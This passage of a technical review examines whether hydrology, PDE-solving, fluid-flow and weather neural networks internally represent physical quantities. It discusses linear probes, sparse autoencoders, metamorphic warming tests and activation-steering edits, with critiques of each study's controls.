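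The inputs that drive a cell are better evidence. Kratzert and colleagues took the cell that best matched the snowpack and calculated how much each day's weather contributed to the cell's value. Precipitation raised the value and sunshine lowered it, but only when the temperature was near or below freezing. The value fell as the weather warmed. A cell that tracked only the season would not depend on precipitation in this way, but the example covers only one cell in one year.

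They also estimated how many days of past weather affect each prediction. In the snowy catchment, this was 10 to 20 days in summer and 140 to 150 days during the spring melt, long enough to reach back to the first snow. A long memory alone doesn't indicate snow, since the estimate also rose to about 120 days in the snow-free catchment's wet season.

### A probe across 669 catchments

A network can represent one water store across many memory cells. Lees, Reece and colleagues therefore fitted linear probes to all 64 cells of an LSTM that predicts river flow in 669 British catchments (*Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, 2022). They used the same probe weights for every catchment, reasoning that a learned concept of soil moisture should work everywhere. The reference values came from ERA5-Land, a global dataset of soil moisture and snow calculated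 from past weather.

The median correlation was 0.85 for the top 7 cm of soil, 0.90 and 0.89 for the next two layers, and 0.77 for the deepest, between 1 and 2.9 metres. For snow it was 0.84 in the 33 catchments with appreciable snowfall. The snow probe therefore accounts for about 71% of the variation in snow, the square of the correlation, not 84% as Lees and colleagues infer. A snow probe fitted to all 669 catchments failed because snow matters in so few of them that the fitting procedure, which penalises large weights, set every weight to zero. A probe can thus fail because of the data chosen to fit it, not because of the network.

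Two controls show how specific the soil result is. The table gives the correlations for the four soil layers in this experiment. The unaltered scores differ slightly from those above.

| Soil layer | Matching data | Memory from another catchment | Memory shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

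Memory from the wrong catchment still gives a fairly high score because British catchments get wet and dry at similar times. Only the improvement from about 0.75 to 0.90 is specific to the catchment. The half-year time shift is a good check on whether the probe relied only on the seasons. The shift turns a yearly wave upside down, which a newly fitted probe can undo by changing the sign of its weights, so a probe that relied only on the seasons would still have scored high.

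Neither control shows that the network had to learn about soil from river flow. An untrained LSTM might score well too, because its memory and ERA5-Land's soil moisture are both functions of past weather.

The linear probe tracks changes in soil moisture but not its absolute level, so its estimates for a catchment with unusually dry soil vary around the British average. Using a small neural network as the probe largely corrected this. The improvement is hard to interpret because the LSTM also receives 21 fixed facts about each catchment, including its soil texture. The more flexible probe may identify the catchment from these facts and add the right average.

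### Four degrees warmer

Planners want to know how rivers will respond to a changed climate, but flow records for that climate don't exist yet. In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) propose metamorphic testing for this situation because it requires only the expected change in the output.

The water balance limits how much river flow can change when rainfall changes. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of rain a year, of which 400 mm reaches the river and 600 mm evaporates. If every rainfall increases by 10%, the extra 100 mm must either flow away or evaporate once the water stores have settled. Yearly flow should therefore rise by at most 100 mm, or 25%, and should not fall. If the climate warms but rainfall stays the same, more water should evaporate and less should reach the river, unless a melting glacier makes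 up the difference.

An LSTM trained on 15 Californian catchments often wrongly predicted that yearly flow would rise with warming. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) recall this result from their earlier work and then test the size of the change in flow. They raised all temperatures by 4 °C in catchments around the Great Lakes and left rainfall unchanged.

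Their test relies on potential evaporation, the amount of water that air and sunshine could remove from ground that never dries out. The Hamon formula calculates it from temperature alone, while the Priestley–Taylor formula also uses the energy from sunlight. The two formulas agree closely on past weather. After the warming, Hamon's value is about 16% higher, and hydrologists generally consider such temperature-based estimates too high.

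Wi and Steinschneider trained every model once with each potential evaporation formula. Under warming, the average flow predicted by three process models fell by 17% to 25% with Hamon's formula, but by only 6% to 9% with the more realistic one. The LSTM predicted a drop of about 20% with either. It received both temperature and potential evaporation as inputs, so it apparently relied on temperature.

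The training data did little to separate the effect of temperature from that of potential evaporation. Suppose potential evaporation in the records is always 20 times the temperature. A network that subtracts half the potential evaporation from the flow then makes the same predictions as one that subtracts ten times the temperature. If the temperature rises by 4 but potential evaporation by only 40 instead of 80, the first network reduces the flow by 20 and the second by 40.

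Training on more varied data did not solve the problem. A network trained on 531 catchments across the United States, many of them much warmer, predicted that flow around the Great Lakes would fall by about 25% with warming. Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of these catchments with almost equal precipitation. In pairs where one catchment was 4 °C warmer, that catchment had about 20% less flow, close to what the network predicted. But it also received about 9% more sunlight, and its potential evaporation was about 20% higher, whereas warming alone would raise it by only about 11.5%. The network seems to have learned the effect of sunlight as an effect of temperature.

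The test has weaknesses. The expected loss of 6% to 9% comes from process models, which may be wrong too. Warmer air with unchanged sunshine and humidity was rare in the training data, and Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge that this could degrade the network's predictions. The results also depend on which inputs are changed to represent warming. When they also updated the long-term climate averages that the networks receive for each catchment, all three of their Great Lakes networks predicted more flow in 15% to 40% of catchments. The comparison between the two formulas is the most convincing part of the test because it requires only that flow should fall less when potential evaporation rises less.

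### Plausible stores, implausible response

A network can have a realistic soil store and still respond wrongly to warming. Suppose it calculates evaporation from temperature alone. In past weather, warm periods are usually sunny, so its evaporation and soil moisture are about right, and a probe would find realistic soil moisture in the network's memory. But when only the temperature rises and sunlight stays the same, the same rule removes too much water.

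In the Californian experiment, some networks learned to predict a process model's evaporation and soil moisture almost perfectly, in addition to the flow. Under warming, their predicted evaporation rose, as it should, but in some catchments their predicted flow also rose, although no more rain fell. This error occurred in more catchments with the networks that had to predict soil moisture than with the ordinary LSTM. Their outputs came from the same memory, but nothing in the design forced the amounts of water to balance.

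We can therefore infer little about predictions for a warmer climate from a probe score for past weather. A failed warming test doesn't show which part of the calculation went wrong or that the network has no soil store. A more recent paper, *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, says researchers have largely not explored whether the internal workings of these networks match defensible mechanisms of streamflow.

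Editing the network's memory could connect the two tests. If a tester changes the memory in March so that the probe's snow estimate rises by 10 mm, the predicted flow over the melt season should rise by nearly 10 mm, with the rest lost to evaporation. Neither Kratzert and colleagues nor Lees and colleagues tried this.

### Memory that has to conserve water

In a mass-conserving LSTM, each memory cell holds an amount of water in millimetres. On each day the network shares the rain x among the cells, moves water between them and releases some of it:

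m = i·x + R·c(t−1),  released = o·m,  c(t) = (1 − o)·m

Here c is the water in the cells, and the gate o gives the fraction that each cell releases. The shares i add up to 1, as does each column of the matrix R, so neither step creates or destroys water. Summing over all cells gives

water stored now + water released = rain + water stored before

for any weights. However, part of the released water goes to a "trash cell" instead of the river. It stands for evaporation and other losses, and the network can send any amount there. The design therefore guarantees that the river never carries more water than came in, but not that the losses are realistic.

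Wi and Steinschneider tested this design around the Great Lakes, along with their own version, in which losses cannot exceed potential evaporation. The table gives median results for catchments and years not used in training. Flow accuracy is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. The low-flow error is calculated over the lowest 30% of flows.

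| Model | Flow accuracy | Low-flow error | Loss under warming depends on the evaporation formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.68 | 27% | hardly |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.65 | 36% | little |
| Mass-conserving LSTM with limited losses | 0.66 | 44% | yes, much as in the process models |
| Three process models | 0.47–0.50 | 47–60% | yes |

The constraints reduced overall accuracy only slightly, though predictions of low flows got noticeably worse. Limiting losses corrected the response to warming, because potential evaporation then directly affects the prediction. Conserving mass was not enough on its own. The process models score poorly here partly because their parameters had to be taken from nearby catchments. When calibrated on the test catchments, they did slightly better than the networks.

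The limit also made the losses more realistic. Without it, the water in the trash cell was sometimes two to five times the evaporation in a satellite-based dataset. With the limit, the losses matched the dataset about as well as the better process models did. Some of this agreement is expected because the dataset also calculates evaporation from the Priestley–Taylor formula.

Strict conservation can make a network less accurate when the rainfall data are wrong. If gauges miss 100 mm of a catchment's 1,000 mm, a strict network has only 900 mm to divide between river and losses, so it must underestimate at least one of them. An ordinary LSTM can learn to correct for the missing water. Wi and Steinschneider note that the limit on losses adds a similar risk, because water may also leave a catchment through pumping or underground drainage.

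### Snow that disappears in winter

A network that treats a catchment as one unit doesn't show where in it the water is. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a snowy catchment in Colorado into 4-kilometre squares. Its network, PECAN, keeps a fast and a slow water store in every square, and a standard routing model carries the runoff to the river gauges. One version conserves water strictly. A relaxed version can add or remove water, which is meant to allow for sources the precipitation record misses.

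The table compares flow accuracy at the catchment outlet over ten test years, again as Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency.

| Network | Trained on this catchment | Trained on 532 catchments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Relaxed mass-conserving LSTM | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| PECAN, strict | 0.76 | – |
| PECAN, relaxed | 0.81 | – |

VIC, a process model on the same grid, scored 0.78. Enforcing conservation made the LSTM trained on this catchment alone less accurate and the one trained on many catchments more accurate. These differences may not hold elsewhere, because the models were tested on only one catchment.

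PECAN's trash cell followed precipitation, with a monthly correlation above 0.9, and peaked around February. It should have followed evaporation, which is highest in summer. The network was discarding snow as it fell, an error visible in its inner stores but not in its flow accuracy. In May and June, when the real snowpack melts, the relaxed version created new water to replace the discarded snow. The strict version could not create water and predicted too little flow, especially in June.

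The training set-up explains much of this. The strict version reads only 60 days of weather and starts each prediction with empty stores, so its prediction for 10 June can't include snow that fell before 12 April. Nothing in training rewards it for keeping February's snow until June. The relaxed version reads 180 days, back to mid-December, but its stores did not resemble a snowpack any more closely, so a longer window alone may not be enough. Wang and colleagues suggest adding an explicit snow component and carrying the stores over from one prediction to the next.

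### When the reference is uncertain

PECAN's stores tracked soil moisture over time better than they tracked snow. Their catchment averages had correlations of up to 0.8 with SMAP, a NASA product that combines satellite measurements with a land-surface model. The spatial match was poor. In SMAP, the soil is wettest in the southwest, while PECAN stores the most water along the western ridge and in the southeast.

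PECAN may well be wrong here. Its training data come from only two river gauges, while the catchment covers about 230 squares. Many different arrangements of the water could produce nearly the same flow at both gauges, so the data leave the map largely undetermined. The internal variables of material models are similarly undetermined.

The satellite product, SMAP, may be wrong too. Its cells are about 9 km wide, so only about 45 cover this mountainous catchment, and it relies mostly on its own model when the ground is frozen or under snow. Wang and colleagues point out that VIC's map of soil moisture looks more like PECAN's than like SMAP's. But VIC and PECAN used the same precipitation data, which put the most snow and rain on the ridges, so they could share an error. A second VIC dataset, driven by different weather data, also resembled PECAN more than SMAP. That makes shared weather data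 a less likely explanation for the resemblance, but VIC's own assumptions could still explain it.

The British data show how much an uncertain reference can affect a score. Lees and colleagues repeated their probe with a satellite soil-moisture product and got a median correlation of 0.64. The satellite product and ERA5-Land had a correlation of only 0.50 with each other. If their errors are independent, then

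r(A, B) = r(A, truth) × r(B, truth)

If ERA5-Land and the satellite product are equally good, each has a correlation of √0.50 = 0.71 with the true soil moisture, and a network that stored the truth exactly would score 0.71 against either. The probe scored 0.85 against ERA5-Land's top layer, so in that case it would also be reproducing some of ERA5-Land's errors. This is possible because the network and ERA5-Land both calculate soil moisture from weather. Alternatively, ERA5-Land could be much better, with a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, compared with 0.56 for the satellite product. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

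One way to avoid the problem is to train a network on simulated rivers, whose stores are known exactly. In *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained an LSTM on 200 years of flow simulated by a process model called SWAT. They looked for the hidden features that best matched SWAT's soil water and snowpack. The matches were only partial, and the snow feature faded much more gradually than the simulated snowpack melted. Errors in the reference values can't explain these mismatches. A probe that combined all 28 hidden features might have done better, but the network's predictions also suggest that it had not fully learned the stores. When it was given estimates of soil water and snowpack from separately trained networks, its typical error on unseen years fell from 0.72 to 0.50.

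## Reading and editing the hidden layers of flow and equation solvers

Doubts about the reference values largely disappear when a surrogate solves an equation with a known solution, because the tester can calculate every physical field accurately before comparing it with the hidden layers. Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) did this in *PHYSSAE* for PINNs that solve twelve equations in one space dimension and time, including heat flow, Burgers' equation and a travelling wave. Their procedure, PhysSAE, combines a sparse autoencoder, linear probes and interventions.

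*A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) points out that a PINN's hidden layers may not match the causal structure of the system even when its residual and error are small.

### From activations to physical fields

Each PINN has five hidden layers of 128 units and returns a solution û(x, t). After training, Patil and colleagues freeze the weights, run the network at 20,000 points in space and time, and record the activations h of a hidden layer, usually the last. They rescale each unit's activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

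A sparse autoencoder then learns to rewrite the activations:

z = max(0, A·h + b),  h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₅₁₂d₅₁₂ + c

Its training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus 0.02 times the sum of the coefficients z. The second term pushes many coefficients to zero. Every direction d has length 1, so the strength of a direction is given by its coefficient alone. A feature is a direction and its coefficient.

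The result is only loosely sparse. In a PINN for Burgers' equation, 177 of the 512 coefficients were active at a typical point, which is more than the number of units in the layer. Multiplying the penalty by five reduced this to 68 and made the features match physical fields somewhat better.

Patil and colleagues next compute physical fields from a reference solution u, such as the steepness |u_x| or the diffusion term ν·u_xx. For each field C, they correlate each of the 512 coefficients with C and keep the largest |r|. They also fit a linear probe that predicts C from the whole layer. They compute both scores on the 20% of points held back from training.

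The probe usually recovers much more than any single feature. For the steepness of a Burgers solution, the probe accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), while the best feature accounted for only 17% (|r| = 0.41). A tester who looked only at single features would conclude that the layer contains little information about the steepness.

### Why the network's own output can't be the reference

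The reference solution must come from an exact formula or a separate solver. A PINN's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer:

û = w_out·h + b_out

A linear probe on the last hidden layer h predicts the network's output û with R² = 1, even if the network's weights are random, because û is a linear function of h and the probe only has to recover the output weights w_out. Derivatives of û are not necessarily linear in h, but they still describe the network's own solution. If that solution is wrong, a high probe score shows only that the hidden layer matches it.

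Patil and colleagues used exact formulas as references where they existed, such as for heat flow and travelling waves, and ran a high-resolution solver for the other equations. Because these references are independent, a poor solution can lower the score.

### What networks score without learning the equation

A network that has not learned the equation may also score high, so Patil and colleagues ran the same analysis on 20 to 23 null networks. Five were untrained PINNs, and the others were PINNs trained on other equations. A score counted as a success only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the null scores, roughly the second-highest.

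The table gives the probe's R² for several fields. The last column comes from a different control, a probe that receives only x, t, the output û and their products up to third order.

| Equation and field | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Null networks, layer 5 | From x, t and û |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, u·u_x | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Burgers, ν·u_xx | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
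| Burgers, size of curvature, \|u_xx\| | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Advection–diffusion, D·u_xx | 0.28 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Heat flow, u_xx | 0.88 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The Burgers flow starts as a smooth Gaussian bump whose leading side steepens into a thin front. The probe recovers the diffusion term almost perfectly from the trained network and hardly at all from the null networks. For heat flow, the trained network also scores 1.00, but so do the null networks, so the score is not evidence that training on the heat equation had any effect.

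Smooth solutions cause this ceiling. The last hidden layer supplies 128 smooth functions of x and t, and a weighted sum of them can match almost any other smooth function. For the simplest heat solution, u = e^(−π²t)·sin πx, the curvature u_xx equals −π²u, so any layer that yields u also yields u_xx. A probe is informative only when the solution has structure that generic smooth functions can't reproduce, such as a front.

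Even for the front, the gap depends on the choice of field. The null networks score 0.15 for the diffusion term but 0.68 for |u_xx|, although the two differ only in sign and a constant factor. This is probably because the curvature is strongly positive on one side of the front and strongly negative on the other. If a network can only produce a blurred field, the two sides cancel in the diffusion term, but |u_xx| still has a ridge in the right place.

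Because the coefficients z can't be negative, the autoencoder needs two features to represent a field that takes both signs. In the Burgers PINNs, adding a second feature of opposite sign raised the R² for u from 0.59 to 0.79. This gain was 0.16 larger than the gain from a random second feature, but the same difference reached 0.27 in null networks. The pairing therefore comes from the autoencoder's design and isn't evidence of learned physics.

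### Does the diffusion score show that the network learned diffusion?

The contrast between 0.99 and 0.15 is the strongest result in *PHYSSAE*. It shows that training on this equation changed the hidden layer in a way that training on other equations did not. Patil and colleagues conclude that trained PINNs represent the individual terms of their own equation, but a simpler explanation is possible.

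A front in Burgers' equation has nearly the shape of a tanh curve, and the network's hidden units apply tanh too. To draw the front, the network needs steep units at the right place. Three such units at slightly different positions give the curvature by simple subtraction:

tanh(x + 0.1) − 2·tanh(x) + tanh(x − 0.1) ≈ 0.01 × the second derivative of tanh(x)

At x = 0.5, the left side is −0.00723 and the right side is −0.00727. So a probe could read the diffusion term from any network that has learned where the front is, even if it never used the equation.

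A null network trained by ordinary regression on the values of the same solution, with no equation in its loss, would separate the two explanations. If it also scored 0.99, the score would reflect the shape of the solution. *PHYSSAE* does not include such a network in its null set.

### A "travelling wave" that was only time

Some of the PINNs failed to solve their equation. One of these was meant to solve u_t + 30·u_x = 0, which describes a wave moving to the right at speed 30. The exact solution depends only on x − 30t, the position in a frame that moves with the wave. One of the failed network's features still correlated strongly with x − 30t (|r| = 0.96).

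In an earlier version of the paper, Patil and colleagues took a similar correlation as a sign that even the failed network encodes the travelling wave. They compared it with correlations for randomly shuffled fields. But shuffling turns a field into noise, and with 4,000 test points, the best of 512 features correlates with noise at an |r| of only about 0.05, so almost any smooth pattern would pass this test.

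The revised version gives a simpler explanation, which is that the feature tracked time, one of the network's inputs. In this problem x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, so the variance of x is 1/3 and that of 30t is 75. Time alone therefore has a correlation of −0.998 with x − 30t. After Patil and colleagues removed the effect of time, the feature's correlation with x − 30t fell to −0.04.

Comparison with the null networks only partly exposed this error. A linear probe recovered x − 30t from them perfectly, as expected for a weighted sum of two inputs. But the best single feature in the failed network still scored 0.94 on average, above the null threshold of 0.86. Confirming the error required the partial correlation. A tester should therefore also check whether a simpler quantity, especially an input, explains the match.

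Probes found little else in the failed networks. For the PINN trained on the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases separate, probe results were no better than those for the null networks on any field. Probes of the failed wave PINN recovered the solution weakly, with R² between 0.16 and 0.20, compared with at most 0.04 for the null networks.

### Predictions written down in advance

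With twelve equations, several layers and many fields, some impressive matches will turn up by chance. Patil and colleagues guarded against this by preregistering their analysis and predictions before testing further equations.

Patil and colleagues' main prediction was that the probe would recover the equation's terms better from the trained PINNs than from the null networks. This held for the Burgers flow with the Gaussian start, a modified Burgers equation and an advection–diffusion equation. They also correctly predicted that for the KdV equation, which describes shallow-water waves, a probe on the whole layer would recover far more of the steepness than any single feature would.

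Other predictions failed. The KdV steepness was expected to beat the null networks as well, but it scored 0.994 against their 0.997, another case of the ceiling for smooth solutions. For the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population, several features were expected to represent the steepness of the advancing front together, but one feature matched it with |r| = 0.98.

These failures make the successes more credible because they show that the test could contradict its designers' predictions. Patil and colleagues note that an independent replication would be even more convincing, because the same team developed the analysis and wrote the predictions.

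### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can decode a quantity better from the trained network than from the null networks even if the trained network doesn't use that quantity. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), a study of video generators, also distinguishes between decoding a quantity and steering with it. The distinction matters equally for networks trained on planetary orbits.

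Suppose the last layer of a surrogate has two units, a for the speed of a flow and b for its pressure, and the output is drag = 3a. A probe can read the pressure perfectly from b, but editing b doesn't change the predicted drag, so the surrogate doesn't use b to predict it.

An edit can also mislead. If speed and pressure rise and fall together in the data, a probe may read the pressure from a instead. When the tester edits a, the drag changes, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the surrogate uses pressure. The same could happen with the failed wave PINN, where editing the "travelling wave" feature would probably change the output even though the feature tracks time. To get strong evidence that the surrogate uses a quantity, the tester has to predict from the physics how much the output should change, as with the drop of E·δ in the paper clip's stress, and then find that change.

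### Removing a feature from a PINN

To remove feature k, Patil and colleagues subtract its contribution from the original activations and run the rest of the network:

h′ = h − z_k·d_k

They edit h directly instead of using the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the autoencoder's errors don't enter the result. They then measure how much of the total change in û falls in the 20% of the domain where the physical field is largest. An evenly spread effect would put 20% of the change there.

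The share was 48% to 49% for features that matched a field, depending on the layer. It was 21% to 26% for control features, chosen because removing them changed the output by a similar amount, and 27% to 32% for the best-matching principal components.

These numbers look like evidence of use, but they mostly repeat the correlation. In the last hidden layer the change in the output is

û − û′ = z_k·(w_out·d_k)

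which is the feature's own activation map times a constant. If the feature is active at the front, its removal has to change the output at the front. Patil and colleagues therefore also edited layers 3 and 4, where the change passes through further nonlinear layers. But a PINN processes every point separately, so an edit at one point can't affect another. Wherever z_k is zero, nothing changes, whichever layer the tester edits.

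The size of the affected area is no better evidence. At layer 4, 80% of the effect fell within 15% of the domain for the matched features and 14% for the controls. Patil and colleagues conclude that sparse features affect small areas whether or not they match a physical field.

The edit's effect on the residual is a less predictable test. At layer 4, removing a matched feature raised the mean squared residual more than removing a control did, by a factor of about 2 for heat flow and 3.5 for the Schrödinger equation. At layer 5 of the same heat networks, removing a control raised it more, by a factor of about 3. Patil and colleagues had predicted that matched features would matter more than controls for the two later equations, KdV and Fisher–KPP. Removing matched features raised the residual only 8% more than removing controls for KdV, and for Fisher–KPP removing controls raised it about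 eleven times more.

*PHYSSAE* also tests whether removing a feature that matches one term of the equation changes that term more than the others. It did in about half the cases, no more often than for the controls. Every term depends on u, so any edit disturbs them all. The paper gives good evidence that the terms can be read from the network, but little evidence that the network uses them as terms. A PINN may not need to, because it only has to return u, and the training program calculates u_xx by differentiating the network's output.

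### Same maps, different directions

Patil and colleagues trained three autoencoders on each PINN from different random starts. They paired the directions from one run with those from another to maximize total agreement. The average cosine between paired directions was 0.27, where 1 means the same direction. Two sets of random directions reach 0.255, so the learned directions did not recur across runs. The random score is this high because among 512 candidates there is always one that points roughly the right way.

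The activation maps did recur. For each feature, another run contained a feature whose coefficients followed nearly the same pattern in space and time, with a correlation between 0.81 and 0.86. Both findings can be true because the activations vary mainly along three to five of the 128 dimensions. Two directions that agree in those few dimensions can produce nearly the same coefficients even if they differ in all the other dimensions.

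This is a problem for edits because subtracting z_k·d_k also moves the activations along dimensions that hardly vary in normal use, and by a different amount in every run. The constant w_out·d_k can therefore differ between runs in size and even sign, although the feature's map stays the same. This might explain some of the inconsistent effects on the residual. A tester could repeat each edit with several autoencoders and keep only the effects that recur.

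### Vortices behind a cylinder

Most engineering surrogates learn from solver data rather than an equation. Hu and Liu (2025) built the first sparse autoencoder for such a surrogate in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a graph network, based on Pfaff and colleagues' design, on water flowing around a cylinder, where vortices break away alternately from the two sides. The autoencoder converted each mesh point's 128 activations into 1,024 coefficients.

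At every time step, Hu and Liu marked the 10% of mesh points with the highest vorticity, the local rate of spin. They then selected the points where the 50 or so most active features were strongest overall, and counted how many of them were among the marked points.

| Method of selecting points | Share of selected points with high vorticity |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, most variable features | 70% |
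| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by entropy | 64% |
| Overall size of the original activations | 64% |
| Principal components | 57% |
| Random | 10% |

The autoencoder looks very good in the comparison with random points, but the size of the original activations does almost as well without an autoencoder. The score also sums many features, so it can't show that any single feature represents a vortex.

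Hu and Liu did not use an untrained network as a control. The input tells the network which mesh points lie on a wall, and vorticity is usually high at the cylinder's surface, so an untrained network could pick out many of the same points. The 20 most active points did lie mainly on the cylinder, and the selection covered the wake only when it was enlarged to 300 points. Hu and Liu did not edit the hidden layers, so they tested only what can be read from them and had no altered flow to compare with the equations.

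### Moving the vortices in time

In a long rollout, a surrogate may predict the right vortices slightly too early or too late. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, tried to correct this timing by editing the same kind of network. They looked for pairs of features that oscillate at the same frequency a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. Rotating such a pair by an angle φ shifts it in time:

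a′ = a·cos φ − b·sin φ,  b′ = a·sin φ + b·cos φ

If a = cos ωt and b = sin ωt, then a′ = cos(ωt + φ) and b′ = sin(ωt + φ), so the oscillation keeps its amplitude and its phase advances by φ.

The goal was to shift the flow by eight frames, about a third of a vortex cycle. The rotation closed 26% of the gap in mean squared error between the original prediction and the target. The same method closed 16% when applied to principal components and 4% when applied to the raw activations. Of the simpler edits, adding a constant to each feature had no effect, and holding the features fixed made the error almost six times as large.

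The improvement is modest in absolute terms. The error relative to the size of the target field fell from 1.15 to 0.99, where predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1. The correlation with the target rose from 0.34 to 0.47.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the features. An optimiser fitted the angles directly to the target, with eight adjustable numbers per pair so that the angles could vary over time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the number of pairs on the same trajectory they used for the final score. The autoencoder offers about 520,000 possible pairs, compared with about 8,000 for the principal components, so part of its advantage may come from the wider choice. Rotating pairs from a random set of 1,024 directions would be a suitable control, but the study does not include it.

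The target was the surrogate's own prediction shifted by eight frames, so even a perfect result would show only that the edit can imitate a delay or an advance, not that the flow became more accurate. Hu and colleagues do not report whether the steered velocities still conserved mass or momentum. The divergence check would have been easy to run on both the original and the steered flow.

### Adding and removing flow features

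Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, edited Walrus, a large transformer trained on many kinds of simulation, from fluids to exploding stars. Their method needs no autoencoder. They ran Walrus on shear flows with vortices and on smooth, laminar ones, averaged the activations of its last transformer block in each group, and took the difference:

Δ = mean activations with vortices − mean activations without

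During a new rollout they added a multiple of Δ to the activations at every step and rescaled the result to its original size.

Subtracting Δ from a flow with two vortices gradually smoothed them away. This alone would be weak evidence, because Walrus predicts the change from one frame to the next, so an edit that merely suppressed all change would also keep a laminar flow laminar. Fear and colleagues therefore also added Δ to a laminar flow, which produced vortices. Directions made the same way from other pairs of simulations blurred or sharpened the boundary between two fluids, or made vortices form earlier or later.

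Some directions also worked in other systems. The vortex direction increased rotation in a compressible gas, and the speed direction sped up its shock fronts. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no flow, the vortex direction turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation.

The sign of an edit did not always determine whether rotation increased or decreased. In heated fluid layers, adding and subtracting the full Δ both increased convection, with high and low pressure swapped. This is probably because the full Δ has a separate value for each position, so it records where the vortices were. For a regular pattern, subtracting Δ is the same as adding it shifted by half a wavelength, since −sin x = sin(x + π). When Fear and colleagues averaged Δ over all positions, adding it increased convection and subtracting it reduced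 it. In shear flow, the averaged Δ produced smaller, less well-formed vortices, even at a higher strength.

Fear and colleagues acknowledge that whether the altered flows obey the equations is an open question. They report that all fields changed together and looked consistent. But where a laminar flow was far from forming vortices naturally, the edit had to be so strong that it completely distorted the pressure and sideways velocity. They judged the flows by eye and did not compute a residual.

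Some of these edits have a known right answer. The speed direction came from simulations that differed only in frame rate, so a tester could compare the steered flow with the original simulation at a later time. For the diffusion direction, the tester could estimate how fast the steered fluids mix and run a solver with that rate of diffusion. Comparing the solver's flow with the steered one would show whether Walrus simulated a flow with different physics or only made the picture look more diffuse.

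*Physics Steering* also lacks a comparison with random directions of the same size. The chemical system produces spots, spirals or mazes depending on its settings, and steering in a random direction might also turn one pattern into another. A direction computed from two random groups of simulations would be a useful control. Running the procedure on an untrained Walrus would add little, since its predictions would not resemble a flow.

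In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the same model, Walrus. They sorted the autoencoder's more than 20,000 features by their relation to enstrophy, a measure of the total spin in a flow. Some features played similar roles in different shear flows, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond cleanly to the standard ways of decomposing a flow. This is compatible with Fear and colleagues' clearer result, because a difference between two averages can steer a model even if no single feature inside it corresponds to vorticity.

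### Storms with controls

The most carefully controlled edits so far are in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's graph network for weather forecasting. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and predicts six hours ahead at a time. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast's middle layer and found features that follow tropical cyclones, sea ice and daily heating.

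MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the analysis on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also followed daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data do. A feature that follows the seasonal growth of sea ice is therefore weak evidence of learned physics, and MacMillan and Ouellette say they have shown only a correlation. The cyclone feature is more specific, as it followed individual storms across all the major ocean basins. Strengthening it made predicted hurricanes stronger, and weakening it made them weaker. They also checked the altered storms against a conservation law and a balance of forces, which the studies of Walrus and the cylinder flow did not do, and found the storms dynamically consistent.

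Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder to test features that go with rising moist air (convection) and with low-level spin. They changed only the part of each activation f above its usual level on storm-free days:

f′ = f + (α − 1)·max(f − f_normal, 0)

Setting α to 0 returns the feature to normal, and setting it above 1 increases the excess. In seven fast-strengthening storms, returning the convection feature to normal removed a median of 2.5 hectopascals of the predicted fall in central pressure. The median was 3.0 hectopascals for the spin feature and less than 0.1 for control features that fire about as often worldwide.

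The controls show that not every edit weakens a storm, but they may be too weak a test. This formula leaves a feature unchanged if it is at its normal level near the storm, however often it fires elsewhere. A stricter comparison would use other features that are unusually active inside storms.

GraphCast tends to predict such storms as too weak, so Gu and Last also tried to correct it by amplifying the features. When they chose the best α for each storm in hindsight, the median error in central pressure fell by 51% with the convection edit and 42% with the spin edit. When they instead chose α from the other six storms, the convection edit raised the median error from 6.4 to 7.4 hectopascals. The spin edit still reduced it to 2.5, about as good as the 2.3 from correcting each forecast by the average error of the other storms.

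### Used but not readable

Gu and Last also found a very important feature with no recognisable physical meaning. It is active at fixed points of GraphCast's internal mesh. When they rotated the whole atmosphere around the globe, the feature stayed in place instead of moving with the weather.

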